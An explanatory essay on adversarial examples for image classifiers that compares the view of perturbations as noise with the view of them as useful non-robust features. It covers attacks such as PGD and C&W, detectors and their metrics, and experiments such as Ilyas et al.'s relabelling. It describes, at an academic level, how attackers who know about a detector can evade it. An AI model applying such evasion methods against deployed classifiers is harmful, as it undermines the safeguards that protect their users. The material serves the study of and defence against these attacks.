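# Adversarial Perturbations as Noise or as Features, and What Each View Means for Detecting Adversarial Examples

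## Classifiers, confidence scores and detectors

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog and truck. Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with parameters tuned on labelled images during training. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) took a photograph that a standard network labelled a curly-coated retriever and made a near-identical copy that the same network labelled a microwave.

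The weakness is older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces it to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to make adversarial examples for neural networks. They followed the network's gradient, which shows how to change each number in the image to make the network's error grow fastest.

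Researchers disagree about whether an adversarial perturbation is noise that a filter could remove or a signal that the classifier uses as real evidence for a class. Earlier work mostly treated adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the huge number of pixels or by accidents in the training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples exploit patterns that do predict the class, though people cannot make sense of them. What does each view imply for detectors, the programs that try to flag adversarial examples, when they receive only the image and when they also receive the classifier's confidence scores?

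### From pixels to confidence

To a classifier, a colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. The network turns this list into one raw score for each class. These raw scores are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total,

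$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$.

Suppose a photograph of a cat gets logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier outputs "cat", the class with the highest score. Its confidence is the largest probability, 0.844. Its margin is the gap between the two highest logits, here 4 − 2 = 2.

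The softmax formula does not guarantee that a classifier is right 84.4% of the time when its confidence is 0.844. Softmax also discards some information about the logits. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a program that receives only the probabilities cannot recover the logits.

### Perturbations, budgets and attacks

The perturbation is the altered image minus the original. Researchers measure its size with a norm, which reduces all the changes to a single number. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three norms in common use. The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Carlini and Wagner caution that none of these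 norms perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

The retriever's perturbation had an L2 size of 0.7. That network's input has 268,203 values, so a perturbation of this size, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.0014. Ordinary image files store colour in 255 steps, so this change is roughly a third of one step.

The budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation an attacker may use, measured in a stated norm. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) sets an L∞ budget of 3/255, so every colour value may change by up to three steps. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) allows 8/255 in most of its tests. A budget is hard to interpret without its norm, because the size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a perturbation within an L∞ budget of 8/255 can have an L2 size of up to 1.74.

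An attack may be targeted, meaning that the attacker wants one particular wrong class, or untargeted, meaning that any wrong class will do. For detection, it matters more whether the attack prioritizes a small perturbation or high confidence in the wrong class. An attacker would like both, but the two aims conflict. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by which aim they prioritize.

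Minimum-norm attacks are designed to find the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty for failing to fool the classifier. DDN, the attack used for the retriever, reduces the permitted perturbation size when the current image fools the classifier and increases it otherwise.

Fixed-budget attacks try to raise the classifier's error as much as possible within a set budget. The standard one, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps that raise the error and, after each step, brings the image back within the budget if needed. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats PGD as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone.

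PGD does not need to stop when the label flips, so it can go on raising the score of the wrong class. Some invented numbers for the cat photograph show the difference:

| Image | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Probabilities | Confidence | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 2, 1 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 0.844 | 2 |
| After a minimum-norm attack | 3, 3.1, 0 | 0.464, 0.513, 0.023 | 0.513 | 0.1 |
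| After a fixed-budget attack | 1, 8, 0 | 0.001, 0.999, 0.000 | 0.999 | 7 |

The classifier labels both altered images "dog". One barely crosses the decision boundary, while the other gets a higher confidence than the unaltered photograph did. This difference depends on the attack's settings as much as on the algorithm. The C&W attack has a parameter, κ, that sets the target margin. At zero, the image is only just misclassified, and a larger κ raises the confidence but requires a larger perturbation.

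An attack's measured strength also depends on its implementation. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, scored attacks by how close they come to the best result that any tested attack achieves. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, one library's version of APGD (a refinement of PGD) scored 90.9%, while another library's version scored 26%. A defence may withstand the weaker version only because that version is poorly implemented.

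### What a detector does

A detector gives each incoming image a score, where a high score means the image was probably attacked, and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen, Genewein and colleagues used a second, small neural network as an early detector. They paired every training image with an attacked copy, trained the network to tell the two apart, and used its output as the probability of an attack.

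At a given threshold, a detector has a detection rate, the share of attacked images it flags, and a false positive rate, the share of clean images it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both, so neither number means much alone. Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested two early detectors on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and had to accept a false positive rate of 40% to catch 70% of the attacks. Wan and Yang reported much better rates for VoteAlign, their detector for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. Against PGD, VoteAlign caught 99.97% of the successful attacks and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 clean images, while the best rival method caught 95.56% and raised 89.

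Such low rates matter because attacks are presumably rare. If one image in 10,000 is adversarial, a million images include 100 attacks. A detector with a 5% false positive rate would also flag about 50,000 clean images, while one with VoteAlign's rate would flag about 270.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image scores above a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. If three clean images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two attacked ones score 0.5 and 0.9, the attacked image scores higher in five of the six pairings, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and one that ranks every attacked image above every clean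 image gets 1.

A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still be useless in practice. In one of Vashagh and Razavi-Far's tests, on photographs of house numbers, their detector had an AUROC of 0.715 against a C&W-style attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, it caught 2.4% of the attacks, fewer than the 5% that flagging images at random would have caught. The attacked images scored above most clean images but below the highest-scoring few percent, and a practical threshold has to fall within those few percent to keep false positives low.

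### What a detector receives

An image-only detector takes only the image as input. *FeatureLens* (2025), for example, reduces the image to 51 measurements, including some of its frequencies, edges and textures, and feeds them to a simple classifier trained to separate clean images from attacked ones. Such a detector needs no access to the classifier it protects, so it doesn't take into account how that classifier responds to the image.

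A score-reading detector also uses the confidence scores or the logits. The simplest version flags any image on which the classifier's confidence is unusually low. Another uses the energy, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, usually with a minus sign in front. For the original cat photograph, that logarithm is 4.17. Adding 10 to every logit would raise it to 14.17 but would not change the confidence.

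A comparison detector classifies an image twice and flags it when the results disagree. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) places feature squeezing, an early method, in this family. Feature squeezing classifies the original image and then a simplified version, made for example by blurring the image or reducing the number of colours. The second classification can also come from a different model. Vashagh and Razavi-Far train a separate verifier and check the probability it gives to the class that the main classifier chose. If the classifier outputs "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.2, the detector's score is 0.8.

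VoteAlign and the network of Metzen and colleagues don't fit these groups. Both take as input the classifier's internal activations, the intermediate numbers between pixels and logits, so they have more information than the scores alone provide.

### What the attacker knows

An oblivious attacker does not know that a detector is present and tries only to fool the classifier. An informed attacker knows about the detector and tries to fool both. In their 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner call the oblivious attacker "zero-knowledge" and divide informed attackers in two. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's training method but does not have the trained detector. This attacker must build a substitute, attack it, and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the original.

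An informed attacker changes what the attack optimises. Metzen and colleagues proposed replacing the classifier's error with a weighted mixture of the classifier's and detector's errors, then following the gradient to increase that mixture. The resulting image should be misclassified and escape detection.

An attacker's knowledge of the detector is separate from its access to the classifier. "White-box" attackers know the classifier completely, including its parameters and gradients, but they can still be oblivious to the detector. In VoteAlign's reported tests, the attackers have full access to CLIP but their attack ignores the detector, so the 99.97% is a result against oblivious attackers. Detectors that do well against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows about them, which is why *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) asks for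 evidence against both fixed attacks and attackers who know about the detector.

### A toy model

Real images are too complicated for exact calculation, so an invented data set is useful. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) devised a convenient one in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They did not specify its sizes, so the version below uses particular values.

Each "image" has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and 1,001 coordinates in place of pixels. The strong coordinate, $x_1$, equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the 1,000 weak coordinates equals $0.1y$ plus independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise is ten times the size of the signal, so the sign of a weak coordinate matches the label only 54% of the time.

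Averaging the weak coordinates cancels some of their noise. The average, $\bar{x}$, still has a mean of $0.1y$, but its standard deviation falls to $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.032. The mean is now 3.16 standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. Since $\bar{x}$ is Gaussian, its sign gives the right label about 99.92% of the time. This amounts to about 8 errors in 10,000 images, compared with 500 for the strong coordinate.

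A classifier trained purely for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak coordinates. It has no choice if it is to get above 95% by any useful amount. The best possible classifier for this data adds up the evidence from both sources, and its margin in favour of +1 over −1 works out as

$$2.94\,x_1 + 200\,\bar{x}.$$

The 2.94 is the logarithm of the odds 0.95/0.05, and the 200 comes from adding up 1,000 contributions of $0.2x_i$. On a typical image, the strong coordinate contributes about 3 to the margin and the weak ones together contribute about 20. The strong coordinate can outweigh the others only when $\bar{x}$ is within 0.015 of zero. Including it still raises accuracy slightly, to 99.97%.

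An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.2, a fifth of the noise in any one weak coordinate, can shift every weak coordinate by that much against the label. This moves the mean of $\bar{x}$ from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, and the classifier gets almost every image wrong.

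## The case for treating perturbations as noise

In the toy model, the attacker shifts each weak coordinate by 0.2, while that coordinate's own random variation has a standard deviation of 1. Anyone who compared a single coordinate before and after the shift would attribute the change to noise. Researchers first reacted to adversarial perturbations similarly. Buckner (2020) writes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that the consensus had been that networks mislabel adversarial images because they have overfitted, learning accidental patterns in the training set that don't apply to new images. Experiments published in 2019 challenged that view.

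### Three meanings of "noise"

"Noise" can mean at least three things in this debate. A perturbation may be uninformative, so that nothing in it correlates with any label in natural images. It may be meaningless to people, who see only speckle or no change. Or it may be removable by smoothing, so that a slight blur eliminates it and restores the right label. These properties often occur together, but none implies another.

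A date stamp in the corner of a photograph is easy to read and survives a slight blur, but it doesn't help tell whether the photograph shows a cat or a dog. Fine texture can be good evidence about the label even though people hardly see it and smoothing reduces it. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) splits images into low frequencies, which are gradual changes across the image, and high frequencies, which are abrupt changes from one pixel to the next. Networks can learn high-frequency patterns that people cannot perceive but that hold up on new images. Image generators also leave high-frequency traces, and *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (2021) discusses networks that use them to tell generated images from real ones.

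The attack in the toy model is different again, because no amount of averaging removes it. If we lay the weak coordinates out in a row and replace each one with the average of its block of ten, the random variation falls from 1 to about 0.32. The attacker's shift stays at 0.2 because it is the same in all ten coordinates, so smoothing makes the perturbation stand out more. The perturbation looks meaningless to a person, but it is informative because it imitates the other class.

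### From small changes to anomalies

Proponents of the noise view argue that perturbations are small, look like static, and move an image off the distribution of natural images, turning it into something a camera would almost never produce. If so, a defender can filter the perturbations out or spot them as anomalies.

Adversarial perturbations are small. In the best-known example, a network labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change too slight to see. Buckner notes that the network labelled the added pattern on its own as a nematode, with low confidence. This fits the idea that the pattern isn't a picture of anything.

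It is less clear whether perturbations are meaningless to people. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed 396 people pairs of nearly identical images and asked, for example, which was more like a cat. One image had a perturbation that pushed networks towards "cat". The other had the same perturbation flipped left to right, so that it was the same size but no longer lined up with the image. With unlimited viewing time, people favoured the first image by about 5 to 7 percentage points. The effect is small, but random speckle would not produce it. Studies of cruder images made to fool networks, some of which look like television static, have produced conflicting results. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could often anticipate the network's label, while *What do adversarial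 images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement fell to near chance after controls for the choice of images and answer options.

Whether perturbations are high-frequency, as their resemblance to static suggests, depends on the dataset. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affect a network's output. They were high on CIFAR-10 but low to middling on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The paper calls the general belief that perturbations are high-frequency noise a misconception, which spread because blurring and JPEG compression had worked in early tests, most of them on CIFAR-10. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that the frequencies also depend on which ones the attacked network favours.

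The argument depends most on its third step, that adversarial examples lie off the distribution of natural images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who made the panda example, compared networks to a "Potemkin village" that looks convincing on natural data but fails at improbable points. Two other arguments support this step more explicitly.

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argue that attacked images must have a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. A statistical test with enough examples must therefore find the difference. This argument is sound for large batches but shows little about any single image. Every classifier mislabels some natural images, and a collection of only those images would also differ from ordinary data, even though no single image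 in it would be strange.

The other argument comes from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017). Natural images probably occupy a thin, curved surface, called a manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Moving along this surface can change what a picture shows. An adversarial perturbation doesn't change what the picture shows, so Feinman and colleagues infer that it must push the image off the surface. But some changes that preserve what a picture shows also stay on the surface. Dimming the light on a dog, for example, produces another natural image of a dog. Whether adversarial perturbations leave the surface therefore has to be tested experimentally, and Feinman and colleagues treat it as an assumption.

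*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) presents a version of this idea without referring to noise. It compares the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class with the set of natural images that people would confidently put in that class. A cat photograph that the network confidently labels "dog" belongs to the network's set for "dog" but not to the human one.

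The evidence on filtering is mixed. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) squared the pixel values, applied a slight blur and took the square root, and the image often no longer fooled the network. *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* (2020) removed frequencies from the perturbation itself. No defender could do this, because a defender receives only the sum of image and perturbation. Even so, removing only the high frequencies or only the low ones was not enough. Accuracy recovered, to as much as 72%, only after both had been dealt with.

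A real filter that removed low frequencies would also damage the image. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images with 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies missing. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10 but by about 35% on ImageNet. Filtering is therefore a promising defence only where perturbations are in frequencies the classifier doesn't need.

### What the early detectors found

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the anomaly idea in its simplest form. Principal component analysis ranks the directions in which a set of images varies, from the most variable to the least. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers and so has 3,072 components, and natural images vary little along the lowest-ranked ones. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) explains that people would notice changes to the top-ranked components, so an attacker's perturbation should be mostly in the low-ranked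 ones.

Their detector rescaled each component by its usual spread, then used the variance among the low-ranked ones (from the 2,500th onward on CIFAR-10) as its only score. It achieved an AUROC of 1 on all three data sets against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step along the sign of the gradient. Against an attack that takes many small steps, the AUROC was 0.924 on Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), 0.928 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits). The test included only adversarial images that the network assigned to the target class with more than 50% confidence.

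On MNIST, every FGSM image scored more than 10 billion standard deviations above the clean average. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the borders of the digit images, which are almost always blank. The last principal components consist mostly of border pixels, so the detector was in effect checking whether those pixels were still blank. Carlini and Wagner also found the method ineffective on CIFAR-10.

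Grosse and colleagues compared batches of images. Their main measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, uses the function whose average differs most between two samples. They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size if the test distinguished the attacked batch from clean data in all 200 repetitions. Fifty attacked inputs were usually enough, and ten were enough for an attack on a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier. On MNIST, the test needed 100 for the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changed about 20 pixels per image. Even with 500 examples, it failed to detect an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel.

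The same experiments show that being unusual has little to do with being adversarial. Clean MNIST images had a discrepancy of 0.105 from the training data. A strong FGSM attack raised it to 0.603, but ordinary blurring raised it to 1.021 and subsampling to 2.159. A defender who relied on this measure would find blurred or subsampled images more suspicious than attacked ones.

Grosse and colleagues added an "outlier" class to the classifier and trained the classifier on attacked images so that it could flag single images. On MNIST, it caught over 99% of FGSM images when trained on FGSM, and about 84% of JSMA images when trained on JSMA. A network trained only on FGSM caught fewer than 10% of JSMA images, although training on JSMA carried over to FGSM. If all perturbations shared one noise-like signature, training should have carried over in both directions.

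Feinman and colleagues combined two signals from inside the classifier to detect adversarial examples. Density measures how close an image lies to training images of the predicted class, based on activations in the network's last hidden layer. Uncertainty measures how much the network's outputs vary over 50 runs, each with randomly chosen units switched off. Density should catch images that land far from the wrong class, and uncertainty should catch those that land near it but close to the decision boundary. Together the two signals gave an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

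Their "not adversarial" group included images with random noise of the same size as the perturbations, so the detector had to tell attacks apart from random noise. On CIFAR-10, the random noise lowered the network's accuracy from 82.6% to 79.2%, while the attacks lowered it to about 7% or less.

The two signals also did not always change together. Uncertainty rose for 83% of CIFAR-10 images when the attack stopped as soon as the label flipped, but for only 4% when the attack continued well past that point. Density fell for 99% of images in the longer attack, so an adversarial example can be far from the training data and still have unusually low uncertainty.

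*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the anomaly approach, applying it to models that handle both images and text. Such a model turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding. Clean embeddings vary mostly along a few directions, and more of an attacked embedding's length lies outside those directions. On ImageNet photographs, the distance to the ten nearest clean embeddings gave an AUROC of 0.986 against an attack on the image embedding of one model, ALBEF. Against an attack on ALBEF's combined image-and-text embedding, the same measure gave 0.519, close to guessing, and the best of the four distance measures reached only 0.81.

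Most of these figures come from attacks that ignored the detector. For the outlier class, however, Grosse and colleagues computed the attacks on the extended classifier itself and steered JSMA towards an ordinary class instead of the outlier class. Carlini and Wagner still got past all three early detectors with stronger attacks.

### Direction matters more than size

Feinman and colleagues' comparison with random noise points to the main objection to the noise view. The toy model makes it exact. Shift each of the 1,000 weak coordinates by 0.2, up or down at random. The shifts mostly cancel, and their average typically moves by

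$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.006.$$

An attacker instead shifts every coordinate by 0.2 against the label. This moves the average by the full 0.2, about 32 times as far as the random perturbation does. The two perturbations are equally large in the L0, L2 and L∞ norms. The random one changes the classifier's margin by about 1.3, compared with a typical margin of about 23, and has almost no effect on accuracy. The attacker's perturbation changes the margin by 40, more than enough to flip the predicted label.

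Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for an image of $d$ numbers, a random perturbation must be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as one in the best direction to change the label, provided that the decision boundary isn't too curved. For ImageNet networks, that factor is about 400. If the attacker can choose the direction only within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, the factor is $\sqrt{d/m}$, so control over 1% of the dimensions reduces it to 10. For four networks, the average measured ratio was within 10% of the value given by this formula.

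A perturbation's small size is no reason to think of it as noise, because the damage comes entirely from its direction. Random noise of the same size would do nothing.

Defenders of the noise view can reasonably reply that a direction can be specific to one model and still be uninformative about the data. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem for linear classifiers holds for any weights, including random ones, so the $\sqrt{d}$ advantage comes from geometry and would exist even if the classifier had learned nothing.

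A small extension of the toy model shows how this could happen. Give each image 1,000 extra coordinates of pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and no connection to the label. The best classifier would ignore them, but suppose an overfitted one puts a weight of 0.2 on each, positive or negative by chance. These weights are as large as those on the real weak coordinates, yet accuracy on clean images falls only from 99.97% to about 99.4%. An attacker who shifts every extra coordinate by 0.2, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the margin by 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 40, exactly as far as the attack on the informative coordinates did. The classifier then mislabels about 97% of images.

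The perturbation is noise in every sense. It is uninformative and would look like static. Averaging in blocks of ten cancels most of it, which cuts its effect on the margin from 40 to about 4 and restores the right label for nearly every image. It would also typically move the margin of a second classifier whose accidental weights had different signs by only about 1.3. Both kinds of attack can therefore exist, and the geometry alone doesn't show which kind affects real networks.

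### What a detector should find if perturbations are noise

On the noise view, an image-only detector should find ample evidence of an attack in the components that natural images rarely use, where activity should be too high whichever classifier the attacker targeted. Forensic methods that subtract a denoised copy of the image and examine the remainder rely on this. The signal should grow with the perturbation budget, as Grosse and colleagues found. It should also depend little on which wrong class the attacker chose, because an uninformative perturbation contains nothing specific to any class. False alarms should come mainly from images that are unusual for reasons other than an attack, such as blur.

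If perturbations are noise, smoothing the image should restore the original label, and feature squeezing depends on this. The model's confidence should be low after a minimum-norm attack, but it can be high after a fixed-budget attack that moves the image into a region with little training data. A detector that uses only confidence would miss such an attack, so it would also need to measure how similar the image is to the training data.

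On the noise view, a perturbation that makes a network label a picture of a cat "dog" exploits an accident of that network's training. If so, a separately trained network should label the altered picture "dog" no more often than it would label the original "dog" with random noise of the same size added.

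## The case for treating perturbations as features

Ilyas and colleagues perturbed tens of thousands of images to fool one network, gave each image the label the attack had aimed for, and trained new networks on these images alone. The new networks classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. If the perturbations had exploited only accidents of the first network's training, the new networks should have had nothing to learn from them. Ilyas and colleagues call the patterns that the new networks learned non-robust features.

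### Useful features and robust features

In their framework, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into one number. It could measure how furry the image looks, or it could be the average of the weak coordinates in the toy model. To put all features on the same scale, they shift and stretch each one so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over natural images. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is ρ-useful if

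$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

for some ρ above zero. The left side is an average over natural images, and it is positive when the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. Robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has done the most damage possible to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma,$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. A useful but non-robust feature has a clearly positive average on natural images and a negative one under attack.

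In the toy model, the strong coordinate already has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It matches the label 95% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.2 can push it 0.2 against the label, which reduces its usefulness to 0.70.

To calculate the usefulness of $\bar{x}$, the average of the weak coordinates, we first divide it by its standard deviation. The label moves $\bar{x}$ by 0.1 in either direction and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.032, so the overall standard deviation is about 0.105. The usefulness is 0.1/0.105, or 0.95. The attack changes the 0.1 to −0.1, so the usefulness becomes −0.95. The weak coordinates of an attacked +1 image then have exactly the same distribution as those of natural −1 images, so the attack produces no anomaly on those coordinates.

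In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Gabriel Goh, then at OpenAI, gives a formula for any feature that is a weighted sum of the input values, with weights $a$:

$$\text{robust usefulness} = \mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert_*}{\lVert a\rVert_\Sigma}.$$

Here $\lVert a\rVert_\Sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over natural images, and $\lVert a\rVert_*$ is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change it. That second quantity depends on the norm, so changing the norm can change which features count as robust:

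| Feature | Usefulness | Under attack, L∞ budget 0.2 | Under attack, L2 budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coordinate | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| One weak coordinate | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| Average of 1,000 weak coordinates | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.65 |

An L2 attacker has to spread the perturbation budget over 1,000 coordinates to move the average, but can put all of it into the strong coordinate. A feature is therefore non-robust only with respect to a particular norm and budget.

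Goh also looked for useful, non-robust features in real images, using the task of telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. He took the directions in which the images vary and plotted how useful and how robust each one was under an L2 attack. The high-frequency directions were both less useful and less robust, and no single direction was both very useful and fragile. But he could build a useful, non-robust feature by combining directions, for example by adding many fragile ones together, as the average in the toy model combines 1,000 weak coordinates.

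Ordinary training encourages a network to use any feature that predicts the label, even if it is fragile. Adversarial training attacks each training image and minimises the error on the attacked version, which penalises reliance on non-robust features. Networks trained this way are called robust networks.

### Training on the wrong labels

The main experiment has six steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the CIFAR-10 training images.
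2. Choose a target class for each image. In the random version, the target is any of the ten classes, picked by chance. In the fixed version, it is the next class on the list, so every cat gets the target "deer" and every dog gets "frog".
3. Perturb the image towards the target class, using 100 steps of PGD within an L2 budget of 0.5.
4. Replace the image's label with the target.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on the relabelled images and nothing else.
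6. Test it on ordinary, unperturbed images with their true labels.

In the fixed version, the new classifier sees thousands of pictures of cats labelled "deer" and thousands of pictures of birds labelled "cat". It never sees a picture that a person would consider correctly labelled. Ilyas and colleagues ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as dogs, birds and insects. The accuracies on ordinary test images were:

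| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% is lower than the 63.3% but harder to explain unless the perturbations contain useful features, because the visible content of the fixed set is misleading. A classifier that learned from what people can see would call a test photograph of a cat a deer, and would score close to zero. The new classifier gave the shifted answer on 16.2% of test images, much less often than it gave the correct answer.

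Ilyas and colleagues repeated the fixed version with a robust network in step 1. The new classifier gave the true label on only 5.8% of test images and the shifted label on 65.5%. An attack on a robust network has few non-robust features to exploit, so the new classifier learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels. This makes it unlikely that the 43.7% came from a flaw in the relabelling procedure.

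### Why pure noise would fail

The toy model reproduces both outcomes. Give every image the opposite label, $t = -y$, and shift each weak coordinate by 0.2 towards $t$. The weak coordinates used to have a mean of $-0.1t$ and now have a mean of $0.1t$, which is what natural images with the label $t$ have. The strong coordinate is unchanged, so it now matches the assigned label only 5% of the time. The best classifier for the relabelled data has the margin

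$$-2.94\,x_1 + 200\,\bar{x}.$$

The classifier has learned the strong coordinate backwards and the weak coordinates correctly. It still labels about 99.7% of ordinary images correctly, because the weak coordinates usually outweigh the strong one.

The overfitted classifier has accidental weights on 1,000 extra coordinates of pure noise. If the attacker shifts only those coordinates, the shifts form a pattern that predicts the assigned label almost perfectly in the relabelled data, so a new classifier will learn it. Ordinary images don't contain this pattern, so after random relabelling the new classifier scores 50% on them, the same as guessing between two classes. After fixed relabelling it scores about 5.5%, because it has also learned to associate the strong and weak coordinates with the opposite class.

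In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), a reply to critics, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues make the same argument in general terms. If perturbations exploited only quirks that carry no information about natural images, a classifier trained on them would depend on those quirks and fail on the test set.

Other researchers have repeated the result, although the accuracy varies a good deal. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) cites an accuracy of 77% on CIFAR-10 from a training set with no correct labels. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) repeated the fixed version with only 10 PGD steps and larger budgets, and reported 33.2% with an L2 attack and 23.7% with an L∞ attack. With the L∞ attack, the new classifier gave the shifted label on 40.4% of images, so it relied more on the visible content than on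 the perturbations.

The effect also appears outside photographs. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random version of the experiment on five sets of small medical images. The new classifiers reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

### Taking the features out

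Ilyas and colleagues also tried to build a training set without non-robust features. For each CIFAR-10 image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the two images produced matching activations in a robust network's last hidden layer. They gave the adjusted image the original's label. If this works as intended, only the features the robust network uses still predict the label.

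They then trained an ordinary network on this "robustified" set, with no attacks during training. It scored 85.4% on normal test images and 48.2% under an attack with an L2 budget of 0.25. Under the same attack, a network trained on the original images scored 4.49%, and one trained on images adjusted using an ordinary network instead of a robust one scored 0.82%. Engstrom and colleagues infer that nothing in ordinary training is enough to cause the vulnerability regardless of the data set, because the first network was trained in the ordinary way and was still fairly robust.

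Training on the robustified set reduces a model's vulnerability but lacks most of the protection that adversarial training gives. At an L2 budget of 0.5, accuracy fell to 21.85%, compared with 70.9% for adversarial training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the test with AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks, and measured about 19% at the same L2 budget and 12% at an L∞ budget of 4/255. Without the usual random flips and crops during training, the L2 figure dropped to about 8%.

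### From accuracy to features

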